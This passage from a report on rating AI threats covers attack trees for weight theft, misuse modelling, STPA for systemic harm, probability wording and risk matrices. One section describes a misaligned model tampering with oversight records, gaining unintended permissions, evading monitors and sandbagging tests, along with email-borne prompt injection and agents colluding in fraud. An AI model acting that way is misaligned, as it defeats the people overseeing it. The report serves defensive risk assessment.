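1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.6%

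Now suppose that the group uses AI. The insider path stays the same in every row:

| Effect of AI on the outside path | Outside path | Either path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Doubles the first step | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Doubles all three steps | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Makes the first step certain | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Makes the second step certain | 6.0% | 6.9% |

Doubling the probability of the second or third step alone would also have given 2.2%, because doubling any one factor doubles the product. The second step is the bottleneck because its probability has the most room to rise. It can rise tenfold, while the first step's probability can rise only from 0.3 to 1, a little over threefold. An AI system that gets attackers into every network they try would therefore add less risk than one that reliably gets them from the network to the weights.

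Small improvements also multiply. Doubling the chance of success at each of the three steps makes the outside path eight times as likely to succeed. The British national matrix has a boundary between likelihood bands at 5%, so doubling one step leaves the theft in the same band, while doubling all three moves it up. If testers examined each step separately and found a modest improvement each time, a reader could easily conclude that the overall effect was modest. Testers should therefore try the whole path as well as the separate steps.

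The tree can also show how much a defence reduces the risk. Suppose the company cuts the employee's chance of copying the weights from 0.5 to 0.1. Without AI, this halves the total, from 1.6% to 0.8%. If AI has doubled the chance of each of the three outside steps, the same measure lowers the total only from 5.8% to 5.0%, because most of the risk now comes from outside.

A kill chain is a single path through the tree, with its steps in chronological order. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) starts from representative chains and looks for bottlenecks, which it defines as stages that are especially hard for the attacker and so give defenders a better chance to intervene. Experts estimated the relative resources each stage required in past attacks, and the framework considers which of the resource-intensive stages AI might automate or simplify. This guards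 against judging AI by its help with a stage that already required few resources.

The result still depends on how complete the tree is. RAND's list of 38 attack methods suggests that a tree with two paths leaves out many others, and Schneier acknowledges that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. Leaving out a path makes the total too low, while leaving out a step makes it too high because the attacker must also succeed at that step. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to look for what is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

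The total also applies to only one group. RAND notes that its feasibility scores are likewise for a single operation. If 20 similar groups each made an independent attempt at 1.6%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since several groups may get in through the same weakness or all be shut out when it is fixed. But an assessor who rates "theft of model weights" for the world still has to estimate the number of attempts as well as each one's chance of success. A full probabilistic model would also replace each single figure with a range.

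Stealing a model's weights harms the company immediately, but it harms the public only if someone then uses the model. The theft at the top of this tree is therefore one step in another tree, such as one for a biological attack, in which a terrorist might use a stolen model, a publicly released one or no AI at all. Severity should be rated for the attack on the public rather than for the theft.

### When people misuse AI

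The main parts of the security method still apply when people misuse AI: an attacker, an asset to protect, and a boundary for the attacker to cross. In a cyberattack on a water company, the asset is the water supply and the boundary runs around the plant's control systems. Both lie outside the AI developer's own system, so the developer's safeguards are only one of several defences, and the assessor also has to find out how well the water company protects itself.

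STRIDE transfers to AI less well than attack trees do. A terrorist who pays for an account and asks an AI model for help with a weapon does not need to impersonate anyone, alter any data or gain extra privileges. If the model answers, the software may have worked as its engineers designed it to. None of STRIDE's six categories covers this kind of misuse, but an attack tree that begins with the terrorist's goal can include the model's help as one step.

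The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adapts the method in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The paper advises companies to start from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure, and to write scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses, the stages and the estimated impact. Companies should state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and tools, then find the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. They should also revise the threat model as attackers change their methods. An assessor could rate the resulting scenarios with few changes.

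The Forum also notes that its members' thresholds mostly concern help for low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one capable group.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.01% to 0.1% for each of 1,000 novices, and from 20% to 40% for one state-backed group. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.9 among the novices and by 0.2 for the group. The novices would account for more of the added harm if every attack did the same damage, but the group would account for more if its attack did ten times as much damage as a novice's (2 units against 0.9, counting a novice's attack as one unit).

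### Products that fail without an attack

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adapts threat modelling for companies that build AI into their products. One change concerns the trust boundary, because an AI model may treat outside text as an instruction, whereas ordinary software treats it as data. For example, an assistant that summarises emails might obey a command in one of them. The engineer therefore has to mark every point where outside text can enter the model's instructions, memory or actions, and Microsoft treats all such points as high-risk by default.

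Microsoft also expands the list of assets to include users' safety and their trust in the system's output, so the analysis covers harm that no one intended. For example, a patient might rely on confident but wrong medical advice, or an employee might use a model's output for a purpose its designers never considered. An engineer who begins by asking "who is the adversary?" would miss both cases, because the patient and the employee are only using the product.

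Microsoft also rejects the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It recommends setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

The warning is sound, but it doesn't show that multiplication is the problem. The mistake is to rate a threat by its chance per interaction instead of its chance over a period. A fault that occurs once in a million interactions will occur about 2,000 times a day if there are 2 billion interactions a day. Ranking by impact alone also doesn't help readers of a tiered assessment choose between two catastrophic threats, which they often have to do.

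### When the AI system is the adversary

In the diagram, No Starch Press puts the model in the high-trust zone, where engineers can reasonably assume that processes work as intended. They cannot assume this if the model is misaligned. According to Microsoft, the most serious form of elevation of privilege is when an attacker gets past every defence and becomes part of the trusted system; a misaligned model would already be part of that system.

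Engineers can respond by drawing a new trust boundary around the model and listing everything the model can reach across that boundary, including files, software tools and the people who approve its work. Most of the security method then applies again. For instance, a model could tamper with the records people use to check on it, or obtain permissions nobody meant to give it. A tree for loss of control might require that the model can evade oversight, that it tries to, and that people fail to notice or can't reverse the result.

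The attacker profile is much harder to adapt. RAND measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and its feasibility scores account for whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks. Investigators can study what criminal groups have done to judge their willingness, but evaluators have to infer a model's willingness from tests, and a model that conceals its aims might behave well during them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, often to avoid further oversight. A reassuring result would be weak evidence if the model were good enough at sandbagging.

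Defences that use copies of one model also don't fail independently. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor also misses 10%, independently of the first, only 1% get past both. If the second monitor is a copy that misses the same actions as the first, 10% still get past. An attack tree that treats the two copies as independent steps would underestimate that share by a factor of ten.

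Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, partly avoid the difficulty by replacing "attacker" with a broader term, "threat source". Their method describes each scenario by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For the water company, the environment might be a model connected to the plant's controls, and the enabling capability might be skill at operating them. The threat source could be an outside hacker, a careless operator or the model itself. These three scenarios need different defences and probably differ in likelihood, even though the model and the plant are the same.

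AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* names a threat source for each of four kinds of risk. It attributes misuse to a malicious outsider, loss of control to the model's tendency to undermine human control, accidents to human error or the model's misjudgement, and systemic risks to a mismatch between AI and existing social, economic and institutional arrangements.

An assessor can't profile a mismatch or test it in a laboratory. Shanghai AI Lab ran into this difficulty in 2025, when it tested models in seven areas and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. It gave no zone to collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud, because it classes collusion as a systemic risk that can't be assessed from a model's capability alone. Collusion is among the easier systemic risks to study, since researchers can at least observe several agents in a simulated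 society, but no such experiment can settle how AI will affect employment in a whole country.

### Harm without an attacker

A tree of steps that either succeed or fail cannot represent widespread unemployment from AI well. Such unemployment could happen with no intruder and no broken component, even if every employer made a sensible decision. An assessor could draw a tree in which AI becomes cheaper than workers, employers adopt it, and too few new jobs appear. But adoption is a matter of degree, and the steps affect one another. For example, high unemployment lowers wages, which makes workers cheaper and may slow adoption.

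Safety engineering has methods for systems that become dangerous with no one attacking them. Failure modes and effects analysis examines components one at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when working components interact. Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the whole system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

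1. Name the losses, which are the harms that the people affected would find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
2. Draw the control structure. This shows who or what can direct each process, which actions they can take and what information comes back to them.
3. Ask how each action could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause the unsafe action and lead to the loss.

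In the third stage, the analyst checks every action for four possible problems. Someone may fail to take it, take it in a form that causes harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

STPA can be tried on unemployment with an invented case. The loss is that millions of households can no longer support themselves. The hazard is that employers cut jobs much faster than workers can find new ones. Among the controllers is a labour ministry, which can pay a temporary income to people who lose their jobs to AI. Its action could become unsafe in these ways:

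| Way the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken | Parliament never agrees to fund the payments |
| Taken in a harmful form | The rules reward firms for dismissing staff |
| Wrong time or order | Payments begin a year after the layoffs |
| Wrong duration | Payments stop before most people have found work |

The analyst then looks for causes. Payments might begin late because layoffs take months to appear in official statistics, or because the ministry can't tell which jobs were lost to AI. Each cause is specific enough to investigate. Together, they let the analyst replace "unemployment" with scenarios that raters can assign a probability to, because each has a date and a measurable result, such as 3 million people without work or benefits for more than six months.

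Concentration of power can be analysed in the same way, with courts, legislatures, journalists and voters as the controllers. The hazard might be that a government uses AI to do work that once required the cooperation of thousands of officials. An emergency power that outlasts the emergency would count as an action that lasts too long. But the government may appoint the judges or control what voters hear, and so gain power over the people who are supposed to restrain it. The analyst has to include those influences in the diagram, or it will show safeguards that don't work in practice.

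The evidence for STPA comes mainly from engineering. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA may well miss more when applied to society, because Google's engineers could inspect and change their software, but nobody has a complete diagram of a national economy and a ministry can't redesign one.

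STPA doesn't supply probabilities either. Because it defines a hazard by what happens in the worst circumstances, it will tend to produce severe scenarios. Raters still have to judge how often those circumstances occur. If they don't, a threat analysed with STPA could look worse than one analysed with an attack tree only because the methods differ.

AI developers had made limited use of structured methods of either kind by 2025. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) observed that few established risk-management principles had been applied to frontier AI, and Mylius found that companies' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way to identify hazards. By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had reported that several firms had built threat modelling into their work on cyber risks, where the security method fits best.

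Sometimes an assessor can't write a credible scenario. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* identifies potentially catastrophic outcomes that need more research and threat modelling before the company can measure them rigorously, and doesn't yet treat them as designated catastrophic outcomes. A tiered assessment can similarly list such a threat as "not yet rated" and state what is missing, which is more informative than rating it medium.

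## Rating likelihood

An attack tree gives the chance that a particular attempt succeeds, but the likelihood column of a tiered assessment must give the chance that the scenario happens at all within the period. For most AI threats, this figure is based on less evidence than the severity rating. Epidemiologists can use past pandemics and the way a virus spreads to estimate how many people it would kill, but there is no comparable record of people using AI to make a virus.

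Ziosi and colleagues say that when historical data are sparse or absent, assessors may need expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. They add that researchers have not explored the method's limits for frontier AI in depth.

The absence of past attacks is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose that capable AI models have been in wide use for four years and nobody has used one to carry out a mass-casualty attack. If the yearly chance of such an attack were 1%, the probability of four years without one would be 96%. If the yearly chance were 20%, it would still be 41%. An assessor who initially thought the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of only 70%. Even 70% is too high, because models were less capable in the first year than in the fourth, which makes the earlier years weaker evidence about the current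 risk.

Two further difficulties are specific to AI threats. Attackers choose when to act and can respond to defences, and AI capabilities change while people are still reading the report. Even an assessor with a perfect estimate would have to communicate it, and most assessors do so in words.

### How differently people read the same word

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked over the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what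 odds they had meant. They had agreed on the wording, but their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

No attack came, but that doesn't show which of them was right, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

People agree more closely on the meaning of some likelihood terms than others. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of analysts and policy officials. The most common reading of "unlikely" was 20%, and about 80% of each group answered within ten percentage points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officials came that close to their group's most common answer.

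An obvious remedy is to publish definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, does this, and Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how well it works. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, along with the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with it. One group of 67 people saw the official definitions and could bring them back at any time by clicking a button. Their ranges compared with the definitions as follows:

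| Phrase | IPCC definition | Range fits | Range partly fits | Range entirely outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 16% | 70% | 13% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 8% | 40% | 52% |

This test is strict, because a reader who took "very likely" to mean 88–97% would count only as a partial fit. Strictness is a weaker explanation for the bottom row, because half of these readers put even the lowest value consistent with "very unlikely" above 10%.

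Other volunteers saw the numbers in the sentence, next to the word. This reduced the share of best estimates outside the definitions from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which was still above the official ceiling.

The pattern has held beyond that one campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%.

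In a threat assessment, misreading a word for a low probability is much worse than misreading a word for a high one. A reader who takes a word meant as 90% to mean 70% underestimates expected harm by about a fifth, while one who takes a word meant as 10% to mean 41% overestimates it fourfold, or 41-fold if the author meant 1%. Catastrophic threats often have low probabilities, so words are least reliable for the threats where a misreading would distort expected harm most.

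### Tying words to numbers

Kent's own remedy was a chart of odds. He first listed 11 phrases and attached a number to each, then realised that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. His second version started from the numbers and had five levels:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
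| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Some colleagues thought the exercise gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. The chart would need changes before anyone used it for AI threats. It has no phrase for 15%, or for anything between 2% and impossible. It would therefore have no phrase for either a 1% or a 0.01% chance of a pandemic, although the first carries a hundred times the expected harm.

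Many organisations now have a yardstick, a table that ties each word to a range of probabilities, but the tables conflict. Here is how four of them would label a 20% chance:

| Yardstick | Label for 20% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Probably not | 20–40% |
| IPCC | Unlikely | Below 33% |
| British intelligence, as The Record describes it | Highly unlikely | 5–25% |
| UK National Risk Register 2026 | High | 5–25% |

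The last two rows come from the same country and cover the same range, 5–25%. An intelligence analyst thinks an event with those odds probably won't happen, while an emergency planner thinks a catastrophe with those odds needs a plan. Both uses are sensible, but anyone who copies the word for that range from one document to another without the number will mislead readers.

Budescu recommends printing a numerical range beside a probability word every time it appears, and letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, so that one event is "likely (60–85%)" and another "likely (65–75%)". He would also redraw the official ranges to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived ranges from American readers and tested them on Australian and British readers, about 40% of interpretations matched the ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most interpretations still didn't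 match, so reports would need to print the numbers even with better definitions.

A numerical probability is still ambiguous, however, if the event is vaguely defined. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely. Two readers might disagree about it because they understand "very unlikely" differently or because they differ on what counts as large and abrupt. "A serious loss of control over AI is unlikely" is ambiguous in the same two ways.

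### A fixed scenario and five bands

For the British national register, officials reduce vagueness by defining the scenario before anyone estimates its likelihood. Government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) tells officials to write one reasonable worst case for every risk, drawing on sources such as intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent. The guidance says this stops them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. Departments then estimate the chance of that scenario as a percentage and convert it to a score from 1 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers an earlier edition of the register.

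Without a fixed scenario, raters can appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose one rater imagines a cyberattack that cuts off a town's water for a day and puts its likelihood at 30%, while another imagines an attack whose damage takes months to repair and says 2%. Their scores are 5 and 3, yet each might accept the other's estimate for the scenario the other had in mind. But when the scenario is fixed, the score covers only that scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, warns that a reasonable worst case is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen.

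The boundaries between the register's five likelihood bands are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the last. This suits threats whose probabilities are very uncertain, because two raters whose estimates differ by a factor of two will be at most one band apart, whether the estimates are near 0.5% or 10%. Bands 20 percentage points wide would put almost every catastrophe in the lowest band.

The bottom of band 4 is 25 times the bottom of band 2, but a reader who sees only the scores from 1 to 5 may think that the likelihood has merely doubled. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, who understood a matrix better when its labels rose in the same proportions as the values. The five bands might then be labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

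The top and bottom bands are too wide for some AI threats. The top band includes both 30% and 95%, and the bottom band includes both one in 600 and one in a billion. A bottom band that wide is acceptable for rating a wildfire, but not for an event that could kill most of humanity. An assessor can split it at 0.04% and 0.008%, keeping the ratio between boundaries used in the rest of the scale.

### A likelihood needs a period

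"There is a 2% chance of a major AI-assisted attack" has no definite meaning until the author gives a period. If the chance is 2% in any one year and stays constant, the chance of at least one attack in n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Period | Chance of at least one attack | British band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 3 |
| 2 years | 4.0% | 3 |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 4 |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 4 |
| 15 years | 26.1% | 5 |

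An author could therefore rate the same danger 3, 4 or 5 by changing the time period. The British register rates malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so an attack and a flood that each have a 2% yearly chance score 3 and 4 respectively on the same grid. Readers who compare the two scores will think the flood is more likely.

Changing the assessment period can also create a false trend. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that the government lengthened the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five. A hazard with a 0.5% chance of occurring over two years has about a 1.2% chance over five, so it moves from band 2 to band 3 although the hazard itself has not changed. An assessor who changes the period should recalculate the old ratings before saying that any threat has grown.

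Giving a calendar date, such as "by the end of 2031," also helps, because someone who reads the report two years after publication may count "within five years" from the wrong date.

### Attackers who respond to the assessment

The likelihood of an attack, unlike that of a flood, may depend on what officials have written about it. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) cites an objection by G. G. Brown and L. A. Cox to making probabilities the main basis for decisions about terrorism, which is that the assessor can't account for what terrorists know about the assessment. If a government rates attacks on hospitals as unlikely and spends its money elsewhere, it gives attackers a reason to choose hospitals, which makes the low rating less accurate.

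Suppose that a group will make at most one major cyberattack in the next two years. The assessor puts the chance of an attack on the power grid at 6% and on hospitals at 2%. The government then secures the grid so well that no attack on it could succeed. What happens to the likelihoods depends on how the group responds:

| Situation | Grid | Hospitals | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new defences | 6% | 2% | 8% |
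| Grid secured, group never switches target | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Grid secured, group switches half the time | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Grid secured, group always switches | 0% | 8% | 8% |

If the group always switches, the defences have not reduced the total risk at all, and the published rating for hospitals is now too low by a factor of four. An assessor who treats the original figures as fixed would wrongly report that the defences had cut the total risk by three-quarters.

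Defenders of probabilistic assessment can reply that the 6% figure reflected what the assessor knew, not a fixed property of the group, and that the assessor can revise it on learning that the grid is secure. This is a fair answer to the charge that probabilities treat a human decision like the roll of a die, but it doesn't help an official who set this year's budget using last year's figures.

A more useful reply is to estimate the likelihood separately for each defence under consideration, as the table does. Rozell lists game theory, which models each side's best response to the other, among the quantitative methods for this. But the assessor has to assume what the attackers want and how much they know, and those assumptions may be as uncertain as the probability they replace.

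The objection is also weaker for broad threats than for particular targets. If attackers switch from the grid to hospitals, two rows change in a list of targets, but a national assessment counts both attacks as "AI-assisted cyberattack", so the likelihood in its final column need not change. That column can still mislead anyone who uses it to predict how much a defence would help, but it is a more reliable guide to how worried to be under present policy.

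Brown and Cox's alternative, as Rozell describes it, is to look for robust decisions that maximise resilience. Backup generators, for instance, keep a hospital running whether a cyberattack or a storm cut the power. Rozell cautions that maximising resilience is complex and has its own difficulties. A government can't protect every service against everything, so it will probably still have to ask which failures are likely when it decides which services to protect first.

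### Possible, conditional and likely

Even if testers find that a model can carry out a dangerous task, harm occurs only if someone uses that capability and the defences fail. Intelligence analysts also had to separate capability from likelihood in 1951. The CIA's *NIE-29* noted that the Soviet Union's satellite states had built up their forces and now had the capability to attack Yugoslavia. It treated whether an attack was coming as a separate question, and found that recent indications didn't settle it.

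The chance of harm if a capability exists is a conditional probability, written P(harm | capability), where the bar means "given". To get the overall chance of harm, the assessor combines it with the chance that the capability will exist:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm | capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm | no capability)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that, during the next five years, a widely available model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If so, the chance of a major attack in that period is 8%. If not, it is 1%, because some groups could manage without the model. The overall chance is

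0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1% = 4.5%

An assessor who enters 8% in the likelihood column puts the attack in band 4 of the British scale, one band too high. Entering 50%, the chance of the capability, puts it in band 5. AI adds only 3.5 percentage points of the 4.5% likelihood, since 1% would remain without the model.

The right figure depends on the decision. A government planning hospital capacity needs the overall 4.5%. A developer deciding whether to release a model with this capability needs to compare 8% with 1%, or with the risk if rival models had it too.

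The phrase "technically possible" blurs these figures. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. It is possible for a three-legged horse to win a race, he explained, but people know enough to quote overwhelming odds against it. Intelligence analysts often lack such evidence, and should then say only that an event is possible. Kent also banned modifiers, which ruled out phrases such as "a serious possibility". He thought that "possible", used alone and sparingly, would alert readers to the need for a contingency plan.

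Readers don't follow Kent's rule. In the CIA survey, both analysts and policy officials most often read "possibly" as a 50% chance. If a laboratory reports that an AI model could possibly help someone build a weapon, a minister may therefore think there is an even chance that someone will.

If assessors rate threats as likely just because they are possible, almost every threat on the list will get a high likelihood, since researchers can show that most of them are possible, and severity alone will decide the tiers. The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence about intent as evidence that nobody will try. An assessor who can't narrow the odds can publish a wide range, such as 0.1–10%, and state which tier the threat would receive at each end.

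### How soon a rating goes out of date

The biological example also shows that a rating can become out of date in a single day. When a developer releases a model with the dangerous capability, the 50% becomes 100%, and the chance of an attack over the next five years rises from 4.5% to about 8%. The threat moves up a band even though the assessor's view of terrorists and public-health defences has not changed.

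More gradual change matters too. The calculation that turned 2% a year into 9.6% over five years assumed a constant yearly chance. If better AI tools make an attack steadily more likely, that assumption fails badly over long periods. The figures below all start from a 2% chance in the first year:

| Growth in the yearly chance | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 9.6% |
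| Doubles every two years | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Doubles every year | 5.9% | 50.6% |

The three assumptions give fairly similar likelihoods over two years, but over five years the fastest growth makes the attack five times as likely as no growth does. This supports the UK government's decision to use a shorter period for malicious risks. However, planners can't use a two-year rating for a power station that will take ten years to build.

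An assessor can estimate how long a rating will remain in its band. If the likelihood doubles every d months, it reaches the top of the band after

d × log₂(top of band ÷ present likelihood) months

A threat with a 2% likelihood, in the 1–5% band, would reach 5% after about 1.3 doublings. If the likelihood doubles every six months, that takes about eight months. The 2026 register came out on 14 July, so on this assumption an entry rated at 2% that day should have a higher score by the middle of March 2027.

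Choosing d is the hard part. Researchers can measure how quickly models improve at hacking tasks, but the chance of a successful attack may not rise at the same rate. The improvement may help with a step that attackers already found easy, or defenders may use the same models to fix weaknesses first. Without evidence about those effects, an assessor should try several values of d and report which ones would change the tier.

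Ziosi and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model could do, and people getting around the safeguards. They found that companies often leave this margin out.

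Assessors can allow for AI progress by rating each threat against the models they expect at the end of the period the rating covers. They can also name the events that would trigger a new rating, such as a public model passing a specified test or a confirmed attack like the one in the scenario. Some triggers should be for lowering a rating. If water companies disconnect their control systems from the internet, an attack through those systems may become less likely even while AI models get better at hacking.

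## Combining severity and likelihood into one tier

After rating each threat's likelihood and severity, the assessor combines the two ratings into one tier. Assessors do this in four main ways, and different methods can rank the same threats in opposite orders, as the three invented threats below show. Likelihood level 1 is under 1%, level 2 is 1–5%, level 3 is 5–25% and level 4 is over 25%. Severity uses the earlier scale based on an exchange rate between deaths and money, in which level 3 runs from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths and level 5 starts at 10 million.

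| Threat | Likelihood | Deaths | Likelihood level | Severity level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack on hospitals | 6% | 1,100 | 3 | 3 | 66 |
| B: biological attack | 4.5% | 90,000 | 2 | 3 | 4,050 |
| C: engineered pandemic | 0.5% | 20 million | 1 | 5 | 100,000 |

### Four ways to combine two ratings

The assessor can look up the tier in a grid, multiply the two levels, add them, or let the higher one decide. A grid assumes the least, because its author chooses a tier for each cell separately and needs only to believe that every threat in a cell deserves the same one. The other three methods are formulas for filling in the grid, and they give these scores:

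| Method | A | B | C | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the levels | 9 | 6 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Add the levels | 6 | 5 | 6 | A and C tied, then B |
| Higher level decides | 3 | 3 | 5 | C, then A and B tied |
| Expected deaths | 66 | 4,050 | 100,000 | C, B, A |

Multiplication gets the order exactly backwards. A beats B by 9 to 6, although B has about 61 times the expected harm.

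The levels are ordinal, so multiplying them isn't valid. Severity level 5 starts at 10,000 times as many deaths as level 3, but multiplication treats it as only five-thirds as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet doing so looks reasonable once numbers replace the words. A scale that starts at zero is even worse, because if an assessor scores the likelihood of an unprecedented AI threat as 0, the product is 0 however many people the threat could kill.

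The product also depends on which end of the scale gets the lowest number. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a survey by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who searched a database of petroleum engineering papers for risk matrices and narrowed 527 results to 30. Those 30 papers were published since 2000, recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one that no other paper in the set had used. Five of them gave the lowest number to the worst outcome. If we renumber the invented threats that way, the products become 6 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C. A low score now means a bad threat, so C moves from last place to first, although none of the ratings has changed.

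Adding the levels doesn't have this problem, and there is a good argument for it when the bands grow by a constant factor. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)

If each level is ten times the one below it on both scales, adding levels is the same as adding rounded logarithms. Krisper describes a similar method in carmakers' standard hazard analysis, which adds levels for severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales.

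The example doesn't meet the condition, because likelihood bands grow by a factor of 5 and severity levels by a factor of 100. One severity level should therefore count as much as log 100 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.86 likelihood levels. With that weight, the totals are 11.6 for A, 10.6 for B and 15.3 for C. C now correctly ranks first, but A still ranks above B.

Weights in real scoring systems often have no such basis. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid that gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4, without a stated reason. An almost certain catastrophe scores (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 4) = 4.4. Wall calls this a weighted product, but the numbers in the cells are sums. Weights would not change the ranking in a product, since they would multiply every score by the same 0.24. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management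 blog Eight to Late, gives the hypothetical example of a project that weights financial risk at 0.6, technical risk at 0.3 and organisational risk at 0.1, possibly because the sponsor is the chief financial officer. Some schemes for scoring jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) add up points in a similar way.

In this example, adding puts C above B and multiplying puts B above C, although the risk consultant Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, says the two methods give the same functional results when setting priorities. Rozell gives a case with three factors, each scored from 1 to 6, in which one bioterrorism agent scores 3, 3 and 6 and another scores 4, 4 and 4. The agents tie at 12 when the scores are added, but the second is worse, by 64 to 54, when they are multiplied (Rozell prints 36 for the lower product, which doesn't affect the order). When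 the scores are converted to words, the first agent is rated medium, medium and high, and the second is rated medium on all three factors, so the first looks worse.

Using the higher rating assumes that a threat is as bad as its worst feature. This can be reasonable for combining several kinds of harm, as Talbot does when an accident affects both people and an organisation's reputation. It works badly for combining severity with likelihood, because a nuisance that is 90% likely would score 4 and outrank the biological attack.

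None of these formulas puts B above A. The two threats have the same severity level and A has the higher likelihood level, so any sensible formula, meaning one that never lowers a tier when a level rises, must rate A at least as high as B. The assessor introduced the error earlier, by giving 1,100 deaths and 90,000 deaths the same severity level.

### What the bands hide

A single cell can contain very different threats. The cell for 5–25% likelihood and severity level 3 (1,000 to 100,000 deaths) covers threats with anywhere from 50 expected deaths (0.05 × 1,000) to 25,000 (0.25 × 100,000), a 500-fold range. Risk analysts call this range compression. It is worst when the top severity level has no upper limit. A matrix described in JPT puts a $20 million accident in the same category as one costing $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil spill.

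Wide cells also overlap in expected deaths. B's cell runs from 10 to 5,000 and A's from 50 to 25,000, so a threat in the lower cell can be worse than one in the higher cell. A and B are an extreme pair, chosen from near the edges of their cells. If threats were spread evenly over each cell on a logarithmic scale, a threat from B's cell would be worse than one from A's about 22% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for a first sort, but it is too high for deciding which of two catastrophes to prepare for.

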